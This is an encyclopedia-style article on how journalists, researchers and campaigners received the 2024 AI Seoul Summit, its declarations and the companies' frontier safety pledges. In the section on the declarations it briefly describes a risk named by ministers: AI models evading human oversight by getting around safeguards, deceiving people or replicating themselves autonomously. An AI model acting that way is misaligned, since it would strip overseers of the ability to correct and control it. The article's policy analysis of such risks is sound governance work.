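# Reception and criticism of the 2024 AI Seoul Summit

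## Before the summit: a smaller sequel to Bletchley

The AI Seoul Summit was a meeting of governments, technology companies and researchers on the safety and governance of artificial intelligence. South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted it on 21 and 22 May 2024, partly online and partly in Seoul. It was the second in a series that the UK had opened in November 2023 with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the AI Action Summit in Paris followed in February 2025. Journalists, policy analysts, civil society groups and AI safety researchers disagreed about its worth, and some had formed their opinions before it began. Most early verdicts were based on comparisons with Bletchley.

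### What Bletchley left to its successor

About 150 representatives met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. They acknowledged that frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones, could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also backed a scientific report on the risks, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. On the second day, ten countries and the EU agreed with leading developers to cooperate on testing new models before and after release, as the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records. The UK and the US each announced an AI safety institute, a government-backed body that tests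 advanced models and researches their risks.

All of this was voluntary. Several participants had wanted more, and the UK's summary lists their proposals as topics for later summits. The first is a suggestion that existing voluntary commitments would need a legal or regulatory footing "in due course".

The British prime minister, Sunak (2023), argued for a series of summits in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*. He said one meeting could not keep AI safe, and governments needed a continuing process to keep up with the science and see through the collaborations they had just begun. According to Reuters, he promised a summit every six months. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) set no such interval and said only that the countries looked forward to meeting again in 2024. The UK government's press release *Countries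 agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) announced that South Korea would co-host a "mini virtual summit" within six months and that France would hold the next in-person summit a year after Bletchley. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, described the Korean event as a check on progress that would feed into the French one. France then postponed its summit to 2025, so the six-month interval was kept only once.

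### The programme and the documents

The leaders met by video on the evening of 21 May, from 8:30 to 10:12 Seoul time, with President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea and Sunak as co-chairs. *Prime Minister Kishida's Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the other participants as Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, the US, the UN, the OECD and several AI developers. Japan's prime minister took part through a video message, and Australia joined only in the resulting document. The hosts asked a few participants to report on how they were keeping their Bletchley commitments. Officials had presumably settled the texts beforehand, since an hour and forty-two minutes left little time for so many participants to negotiate.

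Ministers met in person the next afternoon at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology in Seoul. Lee Jong-ho, the South Korean science minister, and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, chaired the two sessions listed in the programme in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The first dealt with AI safety and drew on the interim version of Bengio's report. The second, on "sustainability and resilience", covered energy use, jobs, misinformation and bias. The Korean foreign ministry ran the AI Global Forum, a conference with mostly the same participants, at the same site that day. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Commitment to Responsible AI Development" ... Global AI Companies' 'Seoul Business Pledge'*, Lee announced a second set of company promises at the forum, and the Stanford computer scientist Andrew Ng urged governments in his keynote to regulate applications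 of AI rather than the underlying technology.

The two-day summit produced five documents. Governments signed three of them, which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reprinted in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

| Document | Date | Signatories | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, UK, US and the EU | None: a political statement by leaders |
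| Seoul Statement of Intent, annexed to the Declaration | 21 May | The same ten countries and the EU | None: an intention to cooperate on safety science |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May | 27 countries and the EU | None: a political statement by ministers |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May | 16 companies, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai; four more later | Voluntary |
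| Seoul AI Business Pledge | 22 May | 14 companies, six of them Korean; Cisco joined in August 2024 | Voluntary |

In the three government texts the signatories "affirm", "recognize" and "plan", and they accept no duty that anyone could enforce. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* drew attention to this at the time, and to the lack of specific criteria for assessing safety. (The same article has Chinese representatives signing the ministers' text. That is a mistake: China attended in person, as the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* confirms, but it is not among the signatories.)

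Eight companies signed both of the company documents, so the two are easy to confuse. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments concern severe risks from the most advanced models. The Business Pledge, whose text is in "The World and Japan" Database's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), is much broader and looser. Its signatories promised internal risk management, work on watermarks for AI-generated content, and support for start-ups, internships and services for vulnerable groups, often qualified by "where appropriate".

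### The previews

On 29 April, three weeks before the summit, Reuters published an analysis that influenced the tone of much of the later coverage. Citing unnamed sources, Coulter (2024) reported that far fewer leaders and ministers would attend than at Bletchley. The EU's three chief technology regulators, Margrethe Vestager, Thierry Breton and Vera Jourova, were not attending. The Canadian and Dutch governments said they would not attend either, and Brazil was undecided because it was hosting a G20 event the same week. Geoffrey Hinton, the former Google researcher whose warnings had done much to bring AI risk to public attention, had declined his invitation because an injury made it hard for him to fly. Google DeepMind welcomed the summit but would not confirm that it would attend.

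Coulter's explanation was partly that attention had moved, in the months after Bletchley, from existential risk to the training data and electricity that AI development requires. Disputes over copyright, scarce data and environmental damage were harder to settle and less likely to draw celebrities. Francine Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI, added market concentration to the list. Martha Bennett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, thought that governments' approaches differed too radically for them to get much beyond what they had agreed at Bletchley. Linda Griffin of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thought that no later meeting could match the first of its kind.

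On the eve of the summit, the technology journalist Chris Stokel-Walker took the shorter guest list as a sign that a united global movement had failed before it began, in a Fast Company article republished by Fast Company Middle East as *The global AI safety movement is already dead*. Igor Szpotakowski, who researches AI law at Newcastle University, told him he expected a technical, low-key event with no major announcements from leaders or companies. Szpotakowski thought that other leaders did not consider Britain and South Korea influential enough to draw them in, and that political tensions had made AI regulation a regional matter. Ivana Bartoletti, chief AI governance officer at the technology firm Wipro, pointed to India as a country that had already set its own course, and Stokel-Walker cited the EU's AI Act and a US Senate policy roadmap as further examples. Carissa Véliz, who works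 on AI ethics at Oxford, said that the talks would mean nothing unless action followed.

None of these people said that the movement was dead, and Véliz told Stokel-Walker that it was too early to tell. Szpotakowski's remarks support the narrower, and fair, point that summits of this kind were unlikely to produce a global agreement while the main powers wrote their own rules. He also predicted no major company announcements, but 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day. Stokel-Walker worried that many of the major contributors to AI would be missing, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI are all listed as official participants.

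In the same week, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that the AI safety movement had died in May 2024. Readers could easily have taken this as corroboration of Stokel-Walker's verdict, and *The AI safety movement is waning* (Capelouto, 2024), a round-up for the news site Semafor, put the two side by side. But Cowen's Bloomberg column, which also ran in The Irish Times as *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more* (2024), was about the movement that grew out of effective altruism and peaked with the 2023 petition for a six-month pause in AI development. His evidence was the Senate's enthusiasm for American AI, record stock markets and the milder tone of some economists and philosophers. He did not mention Seoul. He also thought that the practical work of making AI safer was just starting, through releasing systems and improving them in use.

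### Who took part

The previews were right that the Seoul summit would be smaller. The UK government published a list of participating organisations for each summit, *AI Safety Summit* (2023) and *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Between the two lists, the number of governments fell from 28 to 20, counting the UK itself, companies and industry bodies from 40 to 18, and universities and civil society groups from 46 to 9.

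The claim that governments were losing interest is harder to sustain, and Canada is the clearest counterexample. The office of the Prime Minister of Canada reported that Justin Trudeau joined the leaders' session online and endorsed the Declaration, and Canada also signed the ministers' text. Reuters had reported that Canada would not attend, and Stokel-Walker repeated this as evidence of decline. Canada may have changed its mind, or its answer in April may have concerned only travel to Seoul.

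It is less clear whether the Netherlands attended. It signed the Ministerial Statement but is not on the list of participants, so Reuters may have been right about Dutch attendance. Seven other signatories are also missing from the list: Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, New Zealand and Nigeria. Signing takes a government much less effort than sending a minister, and Australia's part in the leaders' session shows that a country could sign without sending one. Still, adding these eight to the 20 listed governments gives 28, the same total as at Bletchley. Brazil and Ireland dropped out, while Mexico and New Zealand, which had not endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, signed in Seoul. At the top level, the ten countries behind the Seoul Declaration were the same ten that had agreed on safety testing at Bletchley.

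Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson responded to the criticism in CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. They granted that attendance was down and news coverage a bit lower, but said this was to be expected of a "mini summit". They judged that the event had kept up the momentum of Bletchley, and cited the growing network of safety institutes as a substantive result. Their explanation is reasonable, since the hosts had used the word "mini" in November 2023, long before anyone declined an invitation. But it is a weaker answer to Coulter, who reported that the organisers had since been promoting an event comparable to Bletchley, because that promotion caused some of the disappointment.

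Mia Leslie of the Institute for the Future of Work, a British research charity, attended a discussion of the summit in London shortly afterwards and wrote that companies had sent legal representatives to Seoul where they had sent chief executives to Bletchley, and that civil society had minimal representation. Her account is second-hand, but the UK government's press release for the company commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, fits it fairly well. It quotes the general counsels of Google DeepMind and Amazon, and the heads of global affairs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The chief executives it quotes are those of Cohere, Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi. However, Korean press reports placed Elon Musk and Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong, at the online leaders' session on the first day. Companies planning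 to sign specific undertakings may also have had good reason to send the people who would have to interpret them.

### What the scientists asked for

On 20 May, the day before the leaders met, the journal *Science* published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024). The 25 researchers who wrote it were less concerned with the guest list than with how little governments had done since Bletchley. They included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI; the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao; and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had died that March. They asked leaders to take seriously the possibility that AI systems would outperform humans across many critical domains within that decade or the next. Spending on training the most advanced models was tripling every year, they wrote, while only an estimated 1 to 3 per cent of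 AI publications dealt with safety. They called on large technology companies and public funders to give at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use.

Because experts disagree about how fast AI will advance, Bengio and colleagues proposed that governments adopt rules that take effect automatically when models reach defined capabilities and relax if progress slows. People who expect slow progress can accept such rules because they would expect the rules to apply rarely.

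They also wanted to shift the burden of proof to developers. Tests can reveal that a model has a dangerous capability, but they cannot reliably show that it lacks one, since the capability may surface in a slightly different setting or after further training. Developers should therefore have to present a safety case, as aviation companies do. This is a structured argument that the system will stay within acceptable limits, made up of claims that evidence could refute. Governments would set those limits, employ experts to check the argument, and hold the developer liable if its claims proved false. For exceptionally capable systems, governments should be ready to license development, halt it, and require security that could withstand state-backed hackers.

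Because legislation would take time, "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" called on the main AI companies to promptly publish detailed "if-then" commitments, stating which safety measures they would take if their models showed particular dangerous capabilities. The commitments were to be open to independent scrutiny.

The University of Oxford's press release, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, compared the US AI Safety Institute's annual budget of $10 million with the Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion. The comparison is loose because the FDA supervises whole existing industries, but the institute is very small even after a generous allowance for that. In the release, Philip Torr, an Oxford engineer and co-author, called for companies and governments to move "from vague proposals to concrete commitments". Russell was blunter, calling for strict government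 regulation instead of voluntary codes written by industry and complaining that sandwich shops faced more rules than AI companies.

Some recent evidence supported Russell. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release. Politico reported in late April that three of the four had not yet given the UK's institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

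The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the companies signed on 21 May, came closer to Torr's request than to Russell's. They resemble the "if-then" commitments that the paper had proposed as a stopgap, and three of its authors, Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Ya-Qin Zhang, welcomed them in the British government's announcement. Bengio added that a voluntary commitment would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

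## May 2024: the wider agenda and the guest list

The Bletchley summit had "safety" in its name, but the Seoul summit's title omitted the word, and its hosts made innovation and inclusivity goals equal to safety. Much of the argument that May was about whether this change improved or weakened the summit series. Critics also complained that the guest list was inconsistent with the goal of inclusivity.

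### Why the hosts widened the agenda

Officially, both new goals concerned the benefits of AI. The British government's page *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) described innovation as promoting new development in AI, and inclusivity as the "equitable sharing of AI's opportunities and benefits".

Korean officials presented the change as the purpose of the event. Song Sang-hoon of the science ministry said the hosts would present three goals to the world, "expanding beyond AI safety alone" (The Asia Business Daily, *One Day Before the 'AI Seoul Summit'*). Wang Yun-jong, a deputy director of national security in the president's office, told reporters that, for balance, participants would discuss AI's positive side as well as its risks (Nam, 2024, *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity*).

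In *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*, Yoon (2024) gave a reason for each goal. He said safety would protect democracy and the well-being of society, while free and open research would give the world economy a new source of growth and help with problems such as climate change. Inclusivity meant that people should benefit from AI wherever they lived and whatever they earned, and he thought AI could not keep advancing without it. He named two dangers, a deepening digital divide and fake news that uses deepfakes, but did not mention biological risks or loss of human control, both of which the Bletchley Declaration covers.

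South Korea also had interests at stake. Nam described the summit as a stage on which countries competed to lead the writing of international rules. In *Opening Remarks* to the AI Global Forum, the foreign minister, Cho (2024), called Korea a leading producer of both AI software and hardware and said it could help shape "the rules of the road". A country in that position would naturally want growth on the agenda. But Yoon's reasons predated the summits. His government had published a "Digital Bill of Rights" two months before Bletchley, with innovation and safety among its five principles.

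The British co-host also defended the change. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, told the PA news agency that the three goals were "all intertwined together" (Landi, 2024, *AI safety summits could help shape UK legislation, Technology Secretary says*). She said that in the first phase, which began at Bletchley, governments set up the means to evaluate models. In the second, from Seoul onwards, they would also consider how to embed safety throughout society, which she called "systemic safety". Her junior minister, Saqib Bhatti, told the House of Commons on 23 May that the UK government saw safety as enabling growth. Britain had already been pairing safety with development since Bletchley, where it announced an £80 million programme on AI for poorer countries. Chatham House's *The Seoul AI summit should put local capacity at the heart* (2024) urged Britain to reaffirm that focus in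 Seoul.

Donelan and Bhatti had a fair case for treating the subjects as connected, but a weaker one for putting them all into one short meeting. The ministers' session ran from 2:20 to 5:40 in the afternoon, so time spent on one goal left less for the others.

### The dilution charge

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the most serious accusation. He heads the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the 2023 petition for a pause in AI development. He told the Guardian in Seoul that the technology industry had distracted governments from AI's threat to human existence, and that the summit's broader idea of safety risked delaying strict regulation. He compared this to tobacco. Scientists linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, but regulation took decades because the industry worked to divert attention.

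Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had a more practical worry. He warned against a "kitchen-sink approach", in which a summit takes on every AI issue at once. His warning fits awkwardly with Tegmark's theory, since it came from a senior figure in the industry that was supposedly doing the distracting. (Anthropic presents itself as unusually concerned with safety, so it may be the exception.)

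Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of CSIS, who largely judged the summit a success, conceded that the criticism "has some merit". Many international bodies already discussed AI, and Bletchley had stood out because it dealt with safety. The Seoul Declaration partly supports their view. In it, the leaders listed the UN, the G7, the G20, the OECD, the Council of Europe and the Global Partnership on AI as places where they would work together. Most of these could host a discussion of innovation or development, but far fewer could host one on severe risks from frontier AI that included China.

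Ima Bello, who represented Tegmark's institute at the summits, started from the same premise. After Seoul, she still described the series to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review* as the only international forum where AI safety dominated the agenda, and one of the few where the United States and China discussed it together. She wanted every risk discussed seriously, whether speculative or already present. Her view and Tegmark's differ greatly in tone, but they can be reconciled, because he objected to playing down the worst risks, not to mentioning others.

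### The case for a broader summit

Other critics of Bletchley had made the opposite complaint, that it dwelt on speculative future dangers and neglected harms already happening. Adam Cantwell-Corn of Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for public involvement in decisions about data, told Computer Weekly that the main gain at Seoul was the attention to known harms. He pointed mainly to an £8.5 million programme of research on protecting society from AI's wider effects, which the UK announced during the summit. He hoped it would open up questions about the future of work, the distribution of public services and the market power of a few companies.

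Andrew Ng objected to the focus on frontier models for a different reason. In his keynote, he called for regulating applications and compared AI to electric motors, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Scholar Professor Andrew Ng*. He argued that trying to make the motor itself safe would result in a very small motor, because the danger depends on what people build with it. Janil Puthucheary, a Singaporean minister, also wanted governments to regulate uses rather than models.

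The motor comparison works well for hiring software or medical devices, where the setting determines most of the harm, but less well for the dangers that worried Tegmark. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon can do so in many settings, and the person asking has no reason to register the use. In the Ministerial Statement, ministers in Seoul listed both a model's capabilities and the context of its deployment as criteria for judging risk.

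Like Tegmark, Ng accused parts of the industry of lobbying, but in the opposite direction. He said some people were campaigning against open-source software to protect their investments. Both men could be right about different companies, but nothing that governments signed in Seoul helps to check either accusation.

Other critics thought both camps had missed the main danger. Geoffrey Cain, who wrote a book on Chinese state surveillance, told The Washington Times (2024) that a central struggle between democracies and authoritarian governments was over who would control the most advanced AI and how they would use it. He thought company pledges could not settle that. The newspaper noted that Russia had stayed away. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, did raise mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons in his video address to the summit.

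The documents support Cain, since none of the three government texts mentions surveillance or military AI. The ministers' paragraph on weapons is about help to "non-state actors", and their promise to set up frameworks for managing risk covers "commercially or publicly available" frontier models, a phrase that appears to leave out systems a government builds for itself. The Bletchley Declaration did not deal with military AI either, so the wider agenda did not cause the omission. South Korea was also addressing these subjects elsewhere. Cho reminded the forum that his country would host a summit on military AI with the Netherlands that September and had co-hosted a March meeting on AI-driven disinformation and digital surveillance.

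### What the declarations contain

The Seoul Ministerial Statement, as Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reprinted it, has thirteen paragraphs on the three goals: six on safety, four on innovation and three on inclusivity. The safety paragraphs are longer on average, so they take up about half of the words.

They are also the most precise. In paragraph 1.3, ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it could meaningfully help people to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. In 1.4 they added models that could evade human oversight, whether by getting around safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or replicating and adapting themselves without human approval. Two days earlier, Bengio and colleagues had complained, in a passage quoted by Dazed magazine, that existing initiatives "barely address autonomous systems". Paragraph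 1.4 does address them, but it offers little beyond a call for more data and an intention to work with developers on safeguards.

A comparison with the Bletchley Declaration, whose text the UK government published, shows some changes that suit the critics and others that do not.

| Subject | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Seoul government texts, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "severe risks"; the word "catastrophic" does not occur |
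| Weapons | Concern about biotechnology in general | Help to non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons |
| Loss of control | "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Evading oversight, deception, autonomous replication |
| Cyberattacks and disinformation | Named as particular concerns | Not named |
| Bias | "bias mitigation" among the issues to address | Not named |
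| Energy use and copyright | Not named | Both named, under innovation |
| Innovation | A "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation | Four paragraphs of the Ministerial Statement |
| Poorer countries | Closing the digital divide and building capacity | Three paragraphs on inclusivity |

The governments dropped the word "catastrophic" and named more specific dangers, such as "autonomous replication", which are more useful to an official who wants to test a model. Innovation and inclusivity ranked higher in Seoul, though the Bletchley Declaration had already opened with AI's opportunities and returned several times to development. The table also shows less for Cantwell-Corn to celebrate than he might have expected. Ministers added energy use and copyright to the list of present-day problems, but their text left out bias and disinformation, which were on the programme for their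 second session.

The deadlines also support the hosts' position. The ministers expected two pieces of safety work before the next summit, the final version of Bengio's scientific report and proposals for the thresholds at which a model's risks become severe. They set no dates for work on innovation or inclusivity.

The ministers' choice of verbs is better evidence for the critics. They wrote four times that they were "committed", each time to promoting AI or widening access to it: support for start-ups, resources for researchers, AI education and advances in the technology. On safety, they used the verbs recognise, acknowledge, affirm and plan. The governments evidently found it easier to commit themselves to encouraging AI than to restraining it, even in texts without legal force.

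The comparison is limited because different groups of countries signed the texts, with China signing only the first, and negotiators may have dropped a word for reasons unrelated to the agenda. Paragraph counts do not show how ministers spent their afternoon, or what they would have agreed at a meeting on safety alone. Most importantly, the wording cannot confirm or refute Tegmark's claim about lobbying, which concerns why governments wrote what they did. The texts do rule out the simplest form of the dilution charge, that the hosts had dropped severe risks from them. Later writers have tended to agree. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* (2025) classes the 2024 meeting, like Bletchley, as a safety conference and dates the turn away from existential risk to Paris.

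### Who was not invited

The day before the summit, six Korean civil society groups published a joint *Statement of Korean Civil Society on the 2024 AI Seoul Summit* (Minbyun, 2024). The signatories included the human rights lawyers' association Minbyun, the digital rights group Jinbonet, and the watchdog People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy. They welcomed the idea of the summit and hoped it would move from abstract principles to concrete rules, but they criticised how the government was running it. They said the official web page did not properly explain how the meeting would work or who was taking part, and that organisations critical of Korea's AI policy "were not even invited".

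They also questioned what inclusion meant. Lee Jong-ho, the science minister, had talked of sharing AI's benefits and respecting linguistic diversity. The groups replied that developing countries and marginalised people should help govern AI rather than be treated only as its beneficiaries or customers. They wanted a forum open to every country instead of "an elite club of a few developed countries". Their statement is blunter in Korean than in English. The English version says the organisers "inadvertently" undermine the value of inclusion, while the Korean version says they damage it from the start.

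The UK government's list of participants supports the complaint about invitations. The only Korean bodies among its nine academic and civil society participants are two universities, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology and Seoul National University. The list includes four Korean companies but no Korean campaign group. It has one African government, Rwanda's, and none from Latin America. The charge of opacity also has some basis. The British government published a programme and a guest list, but the programme lists representatives from 30 countries at the ministers' session, while the guest list names 20 governments. The phrase "elite club" fits the leaders' session much better than the Ministerial Statement, which India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all signed.

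Cho spoke two days after the groups published their statement. He described the AI Global Forum as "a multi-stakeholder platform" that met the need for an inclusive dialogue, and he did not mention their criticism. The forum had mostly the same participants as the summit, so it can't have broadened participation much. In the UK's closing press release, Lee nonetheless credited civil society from various countries with contributing to the results.

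The six groups also accused the science ministry of contradicting itself over Korea's own AI bill. The ministry said it wanted to prevent abuses such as deepfakes, but it defended the bill's lack of penalties by saying that too much regulation could hold back the industry. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada also saw Korea's trouble in passing the bill as a sobering reminder of how hard it is to turn pledges into action. The National Assembly passed an AI act that December, in the turmoil after Yoon declared martial law. Byoung-il Oh, Jinbonet's president, wrote for APC, an international network of digital rights groups, that the act's penalties were inadequate and that it gave people affected by AI no rights or remedies. He also objected to its exemption for AI used for defence or national security, which is close to the gap that Cain had seen in the summit.

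British groups had been making similar complaints since Bletchley. Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute, itself one of the nine bodies on the guest list, told Computer Weekly that the lack of trade unions and civil society had been a big criticism of the first summit, and that the organisers had "not necessarily" remedied it. He said civil society had also had little contact with the leadership of the new AI safety institutes and few seats on their boards.

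Davies understated the problem. Neither official list includes a trade union. The AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Centre for Democracy and Technology, which all work on harms that AI already causes, are on the UK government's list for Bletchley but not on the one for Seoul. The hosts had broadened the agenda to include more of AI's effects on society, but invited fewer of the people who study them. Several organisations concerned with extreme risks, including the Centre for AI Safety and the Alignment Research Center, were also dropped, so the cuts do not seem to have targeted one camp. Universities and civil society groups lost a much larger share of their places than companies did, which the smaller size of the event does not explain.

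Some people wanted other groups invited. Eleanor Lightbody, who runs the legal AI company Luminance, asked for start-ups to be included because, she said, small firms adapt to new rules less easily than large ones. In the Commons debate on 23 May, Chris Bryant, a Labour spokesman, asked why nobody from Britain's £127 billion creative industries had been there. Bhatti replied that work with those industries was continuing, but did not explain their absence. Cantwell-Corn thought extra invitations would not have been enough. He argued that companies fund much academic AI research and control the computing power it needs, so even independent experts tend to see the problem as the industry does. He wanted governments to pay for expertise that did not depend on company money.

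### Hern's verdict

Alex Hern, who covered the summit for the Guardian, wrote there on 28 May that the participants had settled the agreements beforehand and that the agreements could not be enforced. He also noted that the two hosts were promoting different pledges, and concluded that the summit had succeeded mainly by taking place.

The evidence supports his point about the preparation. Nam reported that, a day before the leaders met, Wang had already told reporters their text would probably name safety, innovation and inclusivity as three vital ingredients. It did. Governments usually run summits this way, so this detracts more from the event's drama than from its value.

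Hern was also right about the pledges. The UK government's closing press release, whose headline was about severe risks, promoted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and left out the Seoul AI Business Pledge. The Korea Times (2024) gave prominence to the Business Pledge and its promise that everyone in the world should benefit equally from AI. Even within the British release, the two ministers emphasised different subjects, with Donelan discussing thresholds beyond which companies would not release their models and Lee discussing low-power chips.

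Calling a summit a success because it took place is a low standard, but the hosts had come close to setting it themselves. Donelan told PA in Seoul that Britain's achievement with the summits was to have created "a long-term process to convene the world".

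## The company pledges and whether they were kept, 2024 to 2026

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the easiest of the Seoul agreements to check because the companies promised specific actions and accepted a deadline for one of them. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025, describing how it assesses and limits severe risks from its frontier models.

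### What the companies promised

The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents, has eight numbered paragraphs. The first four describe a procedure:

- **I.** The company assesses a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
- **II.** It sets thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and monitors how close its models are to them.
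- **III.** It explains how it will keep risks below the thresholds, for example by changing a model's behaviour or by protecting its weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy.
- **IV.** It states in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. "In the extreme", it will not develop or deploy the model at all.

In the other four pledges, the companies promised to keep improving these methods, assign staff and money to them, report publicly on how they carried them out, and explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders took part.

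Almost every step leaves the company some discretion. Each company sets its own thresholds, with "input from trusted actors", and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. It may withhold sensitive commercial information if disclosure would cause harm disproportionate to the benefit to society. Its approach "may evolve", provided it publishes the changes and its reasons. The promises apply only to frontier models, and the text does not specify who decides which models those are. It also does not name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty for breaking the promises.

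### The argument over voluntary pledges

The Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group, responded in a newsletter titled *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient*. It recognised the pledges as a version of Anthropic's "responsible scaling policy", under which a company must strengthen its safeguards as its models become more capable. Such policies had been a key goal for some safety campaigners, and the Center thought they would largely have achieved it if the companies kept their pledges. It considered the policies useful as one layer of defence, but argued that companies could break them without serious consequences and that the profit motive would push them to do so. The Center wanted campaigners to put most of their effort into binding law, and suggested starting with the makers and operators of the chips used to train AI.

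Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute made a similar case from the history of medicines. He told Computer Weekly that governments required approval before drugs could be sold, and gave regulators the power to refuse it, without waiting for a settled science of testing. Detailed standards developed from there. Drug companies contribute to the tests but have never set the terms. In a voluntary system, he said, "companies have all the leverage, because they can simply decide to walk away". He also worried that if governments acted late, they might inherit rules that the industry had largely written.

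Adam Cantwell-Corn of Connected by Data described the pledges as a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. He called self-regulation "a classic play" by powerful industries to delay binding rules. Jamie Moles of the security firm ExtraHop pointed out that OpenAI had just disbanded its team on long-term AI risks after about a year, but he did not trust politicians to regulate AI well either. He preferred that company leaders state publicly what they would do and then show concrete examples of slowing down.

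When Computer Weekly asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

Yoshua Bengio, who expected regulation to follow, called the pledges an important step towards an international governance regime, Tech Monitor reported. The most detailed defence came from a reader's comment on the Center's newsletter. The reader, who claimed a fair amount of experience with voluntary commitments in other industries, agreed that law would be stronger but argued that companies would face consequences for breaking their pledges. They would look hypocritical to regulators, staff and the public, and might be liable for deceptive advertising or, if listed on a stock exchange, for misleading shareholders. The reader added that large organisations find it harder to dismantle teams and procedures than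 to create them, and that in many industries voluntary measures were the first step towards law.

OpenAI's disbanded team was already a counterexample to the point about dismantling teams. The claims about reputation and law took longer to test.

### Who met the deadline

The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, published its Seoul Commitment Tracker on 10 February, the day the Paris summit opened and the frameworks were due. It graded the 16 original signatories on their risk policies. Anthropic did best with a B-, and six companies got an F. Ten, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the pledge, though some of these appear to have published incomplete frameworks and others nothing. The Midas Project also found the risk thresholds vague at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. Its director, Tyler Johnston, still called the Seoul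 commitments "an extraordinary step forward".

METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, counts published frameworks without grading them. The December edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with frameworks. Two of them, Magic and Nvidia, signed only in February 2025, when the regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported that they had joined along with China's MiniMax and 01.AI. Ten of the original 16 signatories had therefore published frameworks. The table combines that count with the list of other signatories in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

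| Signatories | Safety framework published | Something narrower published | No framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original 16 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Samsung | Inflection AI, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |
| The four that joined in February 2025 | Magic, Nvidia | None | 01.AI, MiniMax |

The timing suggests that the deadline had an effect. METR's original report, in August 2024, covered three policies. By March 2025 METR listed twelve, and the total was the same that December. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks when they signed, so the pledge can account for at most seven of the ten.

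According to METR's comparison, eight of the ten original signatories with frameworks define dangerous levels of capability, nine state when they would halt deployment, and six state when they would halt development. Only Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI do all three. By this measure, six of the 16 original signatories had put the central promises of paragraphs II and IV in writing.

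Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the research group SaferAI were harsher in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. No company reached 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. They acknowledge that the standard is demanding for a young industry, and they scored the documents rather than the companies' conduct. But they also calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so the demanding standard does not fully explain the low scores.

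They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly justifying the change, although the signatories had promised at Seoul to publish their reasons.

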